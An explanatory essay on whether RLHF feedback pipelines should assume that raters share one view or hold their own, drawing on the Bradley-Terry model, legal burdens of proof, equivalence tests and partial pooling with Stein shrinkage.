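# Should feedback pipelines presume that people agree or that they differ?

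## What a feedback pipeline does when people give different answers

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgments, using a process called a feedback pipeline. Raters (much of the literature calls them annotators) pick the better of a system's answers or give each a score. Software combines these judgments, and the developer uses the result to train or evaluate the system. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

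Raters who see the same two answers often pick different ones. Whoever builds the pipeline therefore has to assume either that each person shares everyone else's view or that they may hold their own, especially when that person has given only a few judgments. The choice matters most in value learning, which means inferring what people value from their judgments or behavior so that a system can act on it. Wrongly assuming agreement trains the system on a view that some people do not hold, while wrongly assuming difference leads it to treat slips and misunderstandings as evidence of what people care about.

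### One judgment, step by step

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version September 2026) describes a pipeline with three steps. First, the developer teaches a language model to follow requests. Next, the developer collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them. This second model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

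One question in MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. It has two answers, a 356-word one that works through a numbered list of factors and a 53-word one that says it depends on the person. Four raters judged each pair of answers in the dataset, marking a slight or strong preference for one answer or calling a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the necklace pair as an example of raters disagreeing over length. Suppose that three of the four preferred the long answer and the fourth strongly preferred the short one.

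The pipeline now discards most of the information in the fourth rater's judgment. Most developers first reduce the scale to "chosen" and "rejected", which removes the strength of her preference. Lambert notes that Meta used preference strength when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank. The standard next step is to combine the raters' choices by majority vote, which selects the long answer and leaves no record of her vote. Some developers instead enter every rater's choice as a separate training example, which preserves her choice but not the fact that it was hers. Others discard contested pairs. The public release of HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from NVIDIA, left out the items with high disagreement. The result is a long list of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

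To make the reward model, the developer takes a language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trains the whole model until its scores predict the raters' recorded choices. In the final step, the language model answers prompts the raters never saw, and the reward model scores the answers in the raters' place. A training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

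### Where the rater drops out

Nearly all of this rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, A and B for two answers, and r for the score. Then

P(a rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. The higher-scoring answer wins 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 88% if it is 2. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Fitting the reward model means choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable, in practice by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen over rejected) across all the triples.

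The score r depends on the prompt and the answer. It does not depend on who was choosing. To let people differ, the formula would need one more argument, say j for the rater:

P(rater j picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, A; j) − r(x, B; j)]))

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version of this, with a separate reward for each type of person. The standard model is the special case in which r(x, A; j) is the same for every j. Leaving j out of the notation imposes that equality, even if nobody states it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that the formula "implicitly assumes homogeneous feedback".

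With a single r, only chance can explain a split among raters. If three raters in four pick the long necklace answer, and every vote enters the training data, the best-fitting gap in r between the two answers is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The gap for this pair is the same whether each person picks the long answer three times out of four, or three quarters of people always want it and the rest never do, even though these two populations want quite different things from an assistant.

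A developer who fits the standard model therefore presumes agreement, treating people as sharing one view until the data show otherwise. The data are unlikely to show otherwise when the triples carry no names, because nobody can check whether the same people are repeatedly on the losing side.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, but its loss comes from the same formula, so it has the same problem. RLHF and DPO both assume one reward function for the whole population, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) call the "preference homogeneity assumption" in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

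### Still the usual assumption, and a disputed one

Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common kind, and the textbook's example code computes the loss from two numbers, the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, compare seven training methods and list Bradley-Terry as the preference model for four of them. The losses they give for the other three have no term for the rater either. Even *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which is about learning from mixed data, trains its reward models on the plain triples with one score per answer.

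This evidence covers textbooks, surveys and published research, but commercial practice is harder to see. According to Lambert, no open model has yet been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected them, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI-generated preferences goes into the leading models.

The objection now also appears in teaching material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "no annotator effects" among the assumptions of Bradley-Terry and adds that these often fail in practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may disagree, then introduces the standard loss. Liu and colleagues go further, saying that ignoring differences between raters can bias the reward estimates and produce systems poorly matched to the people they are for.

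Researchers who study disagreement have mostly stopped assuming that all raters label alike, but reward modelers still assume this by default. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviewed more than 110 works on disagreement in language processing and found that none of the disagreement-aware models used a single labeling function for all raters. Reward modelers may keep the assumption partly because disagreement-aware models require knowing which rater gave which label. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 review in which only a few datasets reported anything about who the raters were, though more such datasets have appeared since.

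Zhang and colleagues found that raters preferred opposite answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and, once the contested items were restored, 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs where every preference was slight. The reward models they tested favored one answer about as strongly on the disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. They also argue that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes, since over 75% of it involved things like length, complexity or an underspecified prompt.

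The count is solid, but the explanation is weaker. The researchers assigned the causes themselves by reading the pairs, without asking the raters. Their error category covers faults in the answers, such as invented facts, and they have no category for inattentive raters. The 75% figure also combines underspecified prompts with a taste for short answers, which are very different causes.

### Five reasons for a different answer

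The most important reason people give different answers is that they hold different values. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer says there are none, and the other suggests some. A rater who thinks it is wrong to hit an animal will choose differently from one who doesn't, and each would make the same choice again next week. Differences in taste belong in the same category, at least for an assistant that is supposed to give people what they want.

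People may also hold different factual beliefs. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa. A rater who believed that Zuma was still in office would pick the first answer, despite wanting a correct answer just as much as a rater who picked the second.

People may also answer differently because they read the instruction differently. A HelpSteer2 prompt says "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One reply describes itself as a robust, scalable server, while the other prints a command prompt and waits, and both are fair readings. The guidelines for raters can also be read in different ways. In an example from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026), raters have to label "Berlin" in a sentence that begins "Berlin decided".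 Without a rule, some will mark it as a place and others as an organization.

Raters also use the scale differently. One person may give a 60 to an answer that another gives an 80, and Xu and Jurgens report that personality traits such as agreeableness are associated with lenient scoring. Simple comparisons partly avoid this problem, since a harsh rater and a generous one can still pick the same winner. Scoring each answer separately, as raters did for HelpSteer2, does not.

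The last reason is carelessness, as when raters are tired, rush or click the wrong option. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that raters answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of that inconsistency will come from changes of mind or close calls rather than carelessness.

When people give different answers because their values differ, value learning should keep the difference. When a choice rests on a mistaken belief, it should keep the person's wish for a true answer and drop the mistake. If the instruction was unclear, the pipeline should clarify it and ask again. If raters use the scale differently, it should rescale their scores, and if they answered carelessly, it should collect more answers or use better-rested raters. These causes can overlap. For example, how a person reads a vague request can depend on what that person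 thinks an assistant is for.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses a common distinction between systematic disagreement, from causes such as an ambiguous codebook or a rater's stable biases, and random disagreement, from causes such as momentary inattention. The distinction is useful in statistics because random errors cancel as answers accumulate and systematic ones do not. But of the five reasons for disagreement, only carelessness is random. Someone who misreads the instruction today will probably misread it tomorrow, so a consistent answer rules out carelessness but not the other four. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) comes closer to what value learning needs. It counts inattention and unclear guidelines as noise, and disagreement as signal when raters must draw on their personal beliefs and experience. But a mistaken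 belief about South African politics could count as signal under that definition.

How a pipeline should sort disagreements also depends on what the judgments are for. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists subjectivity among five sources of annotation problems and suggests tighter instructions as a remedy. That makes sense for a team that wants to know whether a sentence mentions a city, but value learning aims to measure the rater's values, and instructions tight enough to remove them would defeat the purpose. Misdiagnosing disagreement can also harm raters. The paper describes an earlier study in which managers treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay large numbers of raters, although ambiguous or impossible tasks were the more likely cause.

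### Two extremes and a running example

Suppose that people rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable it is for an assistant to correct a user bluntly. The mean over the whole population is 70. A minority sees the matter differently, and when its members answer carefully their ratings average 40. (If the minority is a tenth of the population, everyone else averages a little over 73.)

Complete pooling makes one estimate for everyone and ignores who gave which answer. Here the estimate is 70, which is 30 points too high for a typical member of the minority. Collecting more answers would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this error. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry reward to everyone's comparisons is also complete pooling, but it uses choices instead of ratings.

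No pooling means making a separate estimate for each person or group using only their own data. A member of the minority who has given a hundred careful ratings correctly gets an estimate near 40, but most people give far fewer ratings. Someone who has answered once gets that answer as their estimate, even if it reflected a passing mood, and someone who has never answered gets no estimate.

Between the extremes lies partial pooling, a weighted average of a person's own estimate and a shared one.

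Suppose two people have each given a single rating of 40. One belongs to the minority and thought about the question. The other would normally say 75, but was tired and took "bluntly" to mean "rudely". Complete pooling assigns 70 to both, which is nearly right for the tired rater and badly wrong for the careful one. No pooling assigns 40 to both, so the large error falls on the tired rater instead. Because the two ratings are identical, each person's estimate depends on what the builder assumed beforehand.

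## What it means to put the burden of proof on agreement or on difference

A builder who has a single rating of 40 from each of two people needs a presumption, which is a default conclusion together with a standard for the evidence that would overturn it. A builder who presumes agreement settles on 70 for both people. One who presumes difference treats each person as having their own view until the data show that they agree, and so settles on 40.

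In *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, Crummey (2025) describes presumptions in court as practical instructions for how to proceed until someone meets a particular burden of evidence. They also work outside court. Crummey thinks that if a friend doesn't turn up for coffee, it is probably right to presume that they forgot, and not that they meant to humiliate anyone.

A presumption is separate from a belief about how much people differ. Courts presume defendants innocent even if they convict most of them. Similarly, a developer might believe that a tenth of users hold a minority view about bluntness and still presume agreement, because it has too few answers to identify them. Another developer with the same belief might presume difference because it thinks overriding a minority is the worse mistake.

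A null hypothesis is the statement that a researcher tries to refute with a statistical test. A researcher who fails to refute it can leave the question open, so the hypothesis is not in itself a presumption. It becomes one when someone treats it as true, for example by testing for differences between raters, finding nothing significant and then merging the raters.

A presumption about whether people agree also differs from a policy for how to act. A company may release one assistant for everybody because one model is cheaper to maintain than many, but still keep a record that its users disagree, and it can change the policy later. A company that concludes that its users agree has no reason to keep such a record.

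### How strong a presumption can be

Lawyers call a presumption rebuttable if contrary evidence can overturn it and irrebuttable otherwise. Under English common law, courts presumed that a child under fourteen could not form a criminal intention. The prosecution could rebut this presumption only if the child was at least seven. A presumption of agreement becomes irrebuttable in practice if the pipeline deletes the data that could count against it, such as which rater gave which answer.

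Rebuttable presumptions differ in what a challenger must do to overcome them. The burden of producing evidence is a duty to offer enough evidence to put the question in dispute, while the burden of persuasion is a duty to convince whoever decides it. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301*, a party facing a presumption in a civil case must produce evidence from which reasonable people could conclude that the presumed fact is false. If the party produces none, the court must treat the fact as proved. But the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it at the start. Indiana Courts' *Rule 301* (2014) is similar but gives a presumption "continuing effect" even after contrary evidence comes in.

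Suppose a developer presumes that people agree, and an employee notices that the same twenty raters keep choosing the shorter answer. If challengers only have to produce evidence, this pattern is enough to reopen the question, and the developer should then weigh everything it knows without favoring either side. If challengers have to persuade the developer, it keeps its single estimate until the case for a real difference meets its standard. Two developers who both say they presume agreement could therefore respond quite differently to the same evidence.

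The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 302* (1980) covers presumptions of both kinds and conflicts between presumptions. When two conflict, the court applies the one that rests on weightier considerations of policy and logic, or neither if these are equal. The court can apply neither because one of the parties still has the burden of persuasion. A pipeline has no such fallback, because the finished system will have to treat a person who gave few or no answers in some way. If nobody chooses the presumption behind that treatment, the software's default settings determine it.

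### Testing for difference and testing for agreement

Statistical tests also assign the burden of persuasion. The usual test for whether results differ comes from meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same question. *Testing for Homogeneity in Meta-Analysis* (Kulinskaya, Dollinger and Bjørkestøl, 2009) explains that researchers use a homogeneity test to decide whether the studies' effects are similar enough to merge into one summary, and that the most common test statistic is Cochran's Q.

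The same calculation works for people. Write yᵢ for person i's average rating and sᵢ for its standard error, which measures how far noise alone typically moves that average. Each person gets a weight wᵢ = 1/sᵢ², so that precise averages count for more, and ȳ is the weighted average over everyone. Then

Q = Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

If everyone has the same view, Q should be near the number of people minus one. The tester rejects agreement only if Q is so large that noise alone would produce a value that large less than 5% of the time. Agreement is the null hypothesis, so anyone who thinks people differ has the burden of proof and must meet a demanding standard.

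Testers usually take the cutoff from the chi-squared distribution. *Misunderstandings about Q and 'Cochran's Q test' in meta-analysis* (2015) points out that Q does not follow this distribution when the studies agree, and that Cochran chose not to use Q itself to test for differences. This is a reason to distrust the exact cutoff, but a better cutoff would not change which side bears the burden of proof.

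Researchers often conclude that an effect is absent because their result was not significant. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls this incorrect. To support a claim of absence, researchers need an equivalence test. This reverses the burden of proof because the null hypothesis is that there is an effect larger than the smallest one of interest (Lakens, 2016). Medical researchers use such tests to check, for example, that a cheaper drug is not worse than the existing one.

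The simplest equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. The tester sets a margin, say 20 points, then tests whether the true difference is below +20 and whether it is above −20. The tester may conclude that the two people agree closely enough only if the data pass both tests. The margin is necessary because no finite amount of data can show that a difference is exactly zero.

Suppose Ana and Ben each rate the acceptability of blunt correction four times. Ana's ratings are 60, 70, 80 and 90, which average 75. Ben's are 30, 50, 80 and 80, which average 60. Suppose also that rater noise, the variation in one person's answers that reflects no difference in view, has a known standard deviation of 20 points. Each average then has a standard error of 20/√4 = 10, and the 15-point difference between them has a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1.

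For the homogeneity test, the weighted average is 67.5, so

Q = (7.5² + 7.5²) / 10² ≈ 1.13

With two people and known noise the cutoff is 3.84, so the tester cannot reject agreement.

The equivalence test requires a score of at least 1.64 on both of its one-sided tests. The data rule out that Ben's true rating is 20 points or more above Ana's, with a score of (15 + 20)/14.1 ≈ 2.5. They do not rule out that it is 20 points or more below hers, because that score is (20 − 15)/14.1 ≈ 0.35, so the tester cannot reject a difference that matters, either.

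Two builders ran valid tests on the same eight ratings, and the tests showed neither that Ana and Ben differ nor that they agree. The builder who presumes agreement therefore estimates 67.5 for both, while the one who presumes difference estimates 75 for Ana and 60 for Ben.

The homogeneity test was inconclusive partly because it has low power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real difference. With four ratings from each person, it would miss a true 20-point difference about 70% of the time. It would miss even the 33-point gap between the minority in the running example and everyone else about a third of the time. A developer who runs this test on sparse data and merges everyone it doesn't flag as different has learned very little about whether those people agree.

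The equivalence test could not have passed with a margin of 20 points, because even identical averages for Ana and Ben would have given scores of 20/14.1 ≈ 1.4, short of the required 1.64. With a margin of 40 points, the actual ratings would have passed, but that margin would also have counted the minority as equivalent to everyone else. Choosing a margin means deciding which differences between people matter, and that decision cannot come from the ratings.

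### Reasons to presume that people are alike

When the data are this sparse, any reason to prefer one presumption must come from outside the data. The classic arguments for presuming similarity come from economics and philosophy, and they justify presuming less agreement than a pipeline with a single reward model assumes.

The economist John Harsanyi defended the everyday practice of comparing two people's utility, roughly the satisfaction they get, even though nobody has direct access to anyone else's feelings. His example in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) is someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most.

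Harsanyi's first premise was that people have to make such comparisons, for instance when they decide which member of a family most needs food. His second was that observation alone can never settle them, because infinitely many hypotheses always fit the facts. People therefore have to choose partly on grounds such as simplicity and avoiding arbitrary assumptions. If two people behave alike, or behave differently in ways that their tastes and education explain, it would be arbitrary to assume a further, hidden difference in their feelings. He concluded that, after allowing for the known differences, we should assume that other people's basic psychological reactions are much like our own.

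He called this the similarity postulate, and accepted that nobody could test it directly. He also put the burden of proof on difference. He argued that we rely on the same postulate when we assume that other people have feelings at all, and that we have no justification for treating someone who looks human as a robot without overwhelming evidence.

Harsanyi also wrote the idea as a formula:

Uᵢ(Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

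Here Uᵢ(Aᵢ) is the utility that person i gets from circumstances Aᵢ. Rᵢ lists the psychological characteristics that come from the person's genes, education and experience, and V represents the laws of psychology that determine a person's satisfaction from their circumstances and characteristics. V is the same for everyone, so all differences in taste come from differences in Rᵢ.

The postulate therefore supports presuming that people have similar psychology, but not that they have similar values. It allows one person to love fish and another to hate it, and Harsanyi warned against judging a fish lover's dinner by one's own disgust. When a rater has answered only once, the pipeline has almost no information about Rᵢ, and a shared V cannot supply it. Harsanyi expected significant errors in such cases, especially when judging people from a very different culture.

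The philosopher Donald Davidson objected that the postulate explains nothing. Suppose that one worker accepts lower wages than another for the same job because he is stronger and finds the work less unpleasant. Doubling every number on his utility scale would not change any prediction about what he will do. So the evidence gives no reason to assume either that the two workers' scales match or that they differ. I think this is a strong objection to Harsanyi's claim that simplicity is a reason to assume similarity, but anyone who averages scores from several people still has to put them on a common scale somehow.

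In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people. They reasoned that a difference in behavior can be explained either by tastes or by prices and incomes, defined broadly enough to include time, skill and knowledge. An economist who settles for a difference in tastes stops looking for other explanations, and can explain any behavior that way, whereas explanations based on prices and incomes have to be consistent with the laws of demand. Stigler and Becker thought economists should choose whichever approach gives more useful results, and argued that theirs did so for addiction, habit, advertising and fashion.

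Stigler and Becker used music as one of their examples. People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. On their account, the desire for appreciation stays the same, but listening builds skill, so people listen more because an hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to.

Stigler and Becker's thesis places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that tastes differ. That burden is heavy because an economist can always look for another hidden price. They admitted that the thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and called it trivial, since it amounts to advice to apply standard economic logic as widely as possible. But they also claimed that assuming differences in taste had never illuminated any significant behavior, and called such assumptions "a convenient crutch".

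This argument does not transfer well to value learning, because a good research strategy for economists is not evidence about what a particular person values. The tastes Stigler and Becker treat as shared are also for general things like music appreciation and social distinction, not for the goods people buy to get them. Callahan (2001), a short critique also titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, notes that in ordinary speech someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now has changed tastes. Raters likewise judge particular answers. Two people may both want to be well informed, but one needs the long explanation and the other already knows most of it. People can therefore have similar values in Stigler and Becker's sense and still want opposite answers. The argument is still a useful reason for a pipeline to look for differences in knowledge or circumstances before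 recording a difference in values.

Davidson's own argument for presuming similarity starts from the problem of understanding a stranger's language. An interpreter has to know what a speaker believes to know what the speaker's sentences mean, but can learn those beliefs only by understanding the sentences. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, quotes his solution, "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied". Under his principle of charity, the interpreter holds belief steady by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, judged by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson thought that interpretation could not begin without this assumption, and therefore that anyone who wants to understand others has to make it. Avramides (2025) still defends that claim in *Charity Goes Deep*.

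He extended the argument to values. An interpreter works out what another person wants partly by seeing which things prompt that person's desires, and has to assume that those things prompt broadly similar desires in them both. An interpreter who found no common values at all would have no grounds for attributing any particular desire to the other person.

Davidson's argument supports shared values more directly than the others do, but it supports only broad agreement. He wrote that his method was meant to make meaningful disagreement possible, not to eliminate it. Two people who agree about thousands of ordinary matters can still disagree about blunt correction. Raters who can read the question already have most of the common ground that the principle of charity requires, and the argument doesn't imply that they will agree on the next contested judgment.

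Charity can still help interpret individual answers. In one of Davidson's examples, a friend looks at a ketch and admires the "yawl", which is a different kind of sailing boat. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he most likely uses the word differently. A builder who sees a rating of 40 for blunt correction might likewise suspect that the rater took "bluntly" to mean "rudely". That would be correct for the tired rater. But a builder who explained every low rating this way would also dismiss the careful rater's 40 as a misreading, although she understood the question.

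## Partial pooling: combining a person's own answers with everyone's

Partial pooling uses a formula to pick an estimate between one person's rating, say 40, and the population mean, say 70. The estimate moves toward 40 as that person gives more answers.

Partial pooling estimates from the data how much people differ, so a feedback pipeline with many raters mostly doesn't need to presume it. Teachers of statistics often present the method as a way out of the choice between the extremes. The University of Toronto's *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models*, a set of lecture notes, recommends it and concludes, "You don't have to choose." But a pipeline still needs a presumption about a person who has given few answers, and about how much people differ in general when there are only a few people or groups to compare.

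### The weight on a person's own answers

Let θ be a person's true position, μ the mean over everyone, and ȳ the average of the person's n answers. Rater noise moves ȳ away from θ. If one answer has a noise variance of σ², the average of n answers has a noise variance of σ²/n. People's true positions also differ from μ, and the variance of those differences is the between-person variance, τ². The estimate is

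estimate = w × ȳ + (1 − w) × μ

Its error is w(ȳ − θ) + (1 − w)(μ − θ). If the noise is unrelated to the person's position, the expected squared error is

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

A larger w lets in more noise, while a smaller w ignores more of what makes the person different. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best compromise:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

In the running example, a tenth of people are at 40 and the rest a little over 73. If everyone within each group has the same position, τ² is about 0.1 × 30² + 0.9 × 3.3², or 100, so τ is 10 points. Suppose the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation σ of 25 points. Someone whose own answers average 40 then gets these estimates:

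| Answers given | Weight w | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 66 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 55 |
| 60 | 0.91 | 43 |

With six answers from each person, partial pooling has a root-mean-square error of about 7 points in estimating people's true positions, compared with about 10 for either extreme. But the careful rater and the tired one, with one rating each, both get an estimate of 66, because the formula stays close to the presumption of agreement when it has so little data.

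If τ is zero, w is zero however many answers a person gives, which is complete pooling. As τ grows toward infinity, w approaches 1, which is no pooling. Fixing τ at zero therefore means that a person's answers can never overturn the presumption of agreement. Even a thousand answers of 40 would leave the estimate at 70.

The Toronto notes apply the method to 919 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses in 85 Minnesota counties. One county, Lac Qui Parle, had only two measurements, which averaged 2.60 on a logarithmic scale. The model's mean for all counties was 1.31. Because counties differed much less than houses within a county, the two measurements got a weight of 0.23, and the county's estimate was 1.61.

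### Lower error in total, but not for everyone

The formula needs values for τ and μ, which the builder has to estimate. In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein proved that shrinkage can reduce expected error even when these values are unknown. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, explains the result for someone estimating several means at once from independent measurements with bell-curve noise of the same known size. The obvious method is to use each measurement as the estimate of its own mean. With one or two means, any method with a lower expected total squared error for some true means has a higher one for others. With three or more, some shrinkage rules have a lower expected total squared error than the obvious method whatever the true means are. Rules that shrink toward the measurements' own average, as a pipeline usually would, need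 at least four means to guarantee this improvement.

The rule for that case sets

w = 1 − (k − 3)/V

where k is the number of means and V is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and their average, in units of the noise variance. If the measurements are widely scattered, V is large and w is close to 1. This is an estimate of the same weight as before, with the spread of the measurements standing in for knowledge of τ.

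Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the rule on baseball. They used the batting averages of 18 major league players after their first 45 at bats in 1970 to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente because he was an unusually good hitter, which would make the test harder. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* had listed with exactly 45 at bats.

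Stein's rule gave each player's own record a weight of only 0.21. The total squared error of the predictions fell from 17.56 to 5.01 (on a transformed scale that makes the noise about equal for all players), and 15 of the 18 predictions improved. The prediction for Clemente got worse. He had hit .400, the rule predicted .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season.

That is consistent with Stein's theorem, which applies to the total error and not to each person's. Efron and Morris note that one person's expected squared error can be up to k/4 times what it would be without shrinkage, so the worst case gets worse as more people join the pool. The worst case arises when one person differs greatly from many others who agree. Their agreement lowers the estimate of τ, so the rule gives little weight to each person's own answers, including the dissenter's.

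Vassend and colleagues conclude that whether to shrink estimates depends partly on the goal. In their example, two people have the same three estimation problems and the same evidence. The one who wants the lowest total error should shrink, but the one who cares about each problem for its own sake should not. A company that wants the highest average satisfaction among its users is like the first person, while one that wants to avoid badly misrepresenting anyone is closer to the second.

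The theorem also doesn't require the means to be related. Vassend and colleagues take an example from Efron and Morris that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. Shrinking all 19 numbers toward their common average still lowers the expected total error, though the gain is large only if the true values are close together. Someone who thinks that cars and batting are unrelated, and whose probabilities express their actual beliefs, would never let one estimate influence the other. So the guaranteed reduction in total error is not evidence that people are alike and does not support presuming that they agree.

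### Capping how far an estimate can move

For cases like Clemente's, Efron and Morris proposed limited translation, which shrinks estimates as usual but never moves one more than a fixed distance from the person's own average. Stein's rule had moved Clemente's estimate by 1.56 standard deviations of the noise. A version designed to keep 80% of the rule's expected reduction in squared error limited the move to 0.68. It gave him .351, very close to his later .346, and changed the estimates of six other players. It also reduced the worst expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the noise variance.

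The cap worsened the estimate for Thurman Munson, who hit .178 in his first 45 at bats, mostly through bad luck, and .316 after that. Stein's rule raised his estimate to .244, but the cap limited it to .218. His estimate had the largest error under every method. The cap raised the total squared error from 5.01 to about 5.8, although a looser cap lowered it to about 4.5. A cap improves estimates for people who really are unusual but worsens them for people who only look unusual because of noise. When their early records look the same, no rule that uses only those records can help one group without hurting the other.

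*Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (Koenker and Gu, 2026) gives the capped rule in two pieces. The estimate is the usual weighted average when the person's own average is near the shared mean. Further out, the rule moves the person's average toward the mean by a constant amount. In the running example, a cap of 0.68 standard deviations of the noise is about 7 points for someone with six answers, so a person averaging 40 gets an estimate of 47 instead of 55.

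Koenker and Gu arrive at this rule by assuming that most people's positions follow a bell curve, but that a small share of people could be anywhere. Ordinary shrinkage makes no such allowance, and they warn that it can "fail spectacularly for some subpopulations or individuals" while doing well overall. They find that the extra protection reduces accuracy only a little if everyone's positions do follow the bell curve. In value learning, the rule would shift some of the burden of proof. People close to the average would still have to show that they differ, but someone whose answers are consistently far from it would have most of the difference accepted.

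### Exchangeable does not mean alike

Statisticians usually justify pulling everyone's estimates toward the same mean by assuming that people are exchangeable. This means the builder, before seeing any answers, knows nothing that sets one person apart from another, so swapping their names would not change what the builder expects.

Exchangeability describes what the builder knows about the raters and does not assume that they agree. It does not limit τ, so a thousand exchangeable people can hold a thousand different views. Clemente was not exchangeable with the other 17 players for anyone who had watched baseball before 1970, because his record from earlier seasons already marked him as exceptional. Similarly, a builder who learns that some raters come from a community where correcting a stranger is an insult should no longer pull them toward everyone's mean, but can still treat people within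 that community as exchangeable.

Exchangeability also doesn't specify how views are distributed. In the running example, they form two clusters, at 40 and 73, not a bell curve. After six answers averaging 40, a builder who knew about the clusters would put the person's chance of belonging to the minority at about 96% and estimate their view at about 41. The weighted average gave 55, a position that nobody in this population holds. After one rating of 40, though, both methods give about 66. The assumed shape therefore matters little when there is almost no evidence about a person, but it matters a lot with moderate evidence, because treating a cluster as the tail of a bell curve keeps the estimates for its members closer to the majority than their answers warrant.

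### Where the default comes back

A near-zero estimate of τ is often not good evidence that groups agree. This weakens the argument in the Toronto notes that the data will show whether groups differ. According to the notes, if the groups don't differ, the estimate will be near zero and partial pooling will become complete pooling. If the groups are unrelated, the estimate will be large and the method will hardly pool at all.

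A common way to estimate τ² is to take the variance of people's averages and subtract the part that noise should produce. The result can be negative, which a variance cannot be, so the software sets it to zero. Everyone then gets the same estimate, however many answers they have given.

The estimate of τ² can be sensitive to a single rating, as Ana and Ben's example shows. Their averages of 75 and 60 have a variance of 112.5, of which noise should produce 100, so the estimate of τ² is 12.5 and w is 0.11. Ana's estimate is then about 68 and Ben's about 67. If one of Ben's ratings had been four points higher, his average would have been 61 and the variance of the averages 98. Subtracting 100 gives a negative number, which the software sets to zero, so the model would estimate that Ana and Ben agree completely.

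Two people are an extreme case, but the problem persists with more. With five people from a population in which τ is 10, bell-curve distributions, σ of 25 and six answers each, the estimate of τ is zero about 27% of the time. With eleven people, it is still zero about 12% of the time. Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, report that zero estimates arise often, especially with few groups. They propose a penalty that keeps the estimate above zero, for cases where a variance of exactly zero was implausible from the start. When the standard method gives zero, their default penalty moves the estimate to roughly one standard error above zero. The correction is sensible, but it requires a builder to judge whether complete agreement is plausible before seeing the data.

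A Bayesian builder avoids the cutoff by starting with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of τ are plausible before any answers come in. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) points out that data can never rule out a τ of zero, because even quite different averages could have come from noise alone. He shows that the choice of prior can therefore greatly affect the result when there are few groups or τ might be small.

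His example is a set of eight experiments on coaching for the SAT, a US college admission test, each at a different school. With a prior that treats all values of τ as equally likely, the results are compatible with a τ anywhere from zero to about 20 points. With a popular alternative, the inverse-gamma distribution, the estimate of τ is lower and the schools' estimates move closer together. Statisticians had used this alternative because they considered it uninformative, and a version of it appeared in the examples for BUGS, a widely used program. Anyone who copied those settings presumed more agreement than they meant to.

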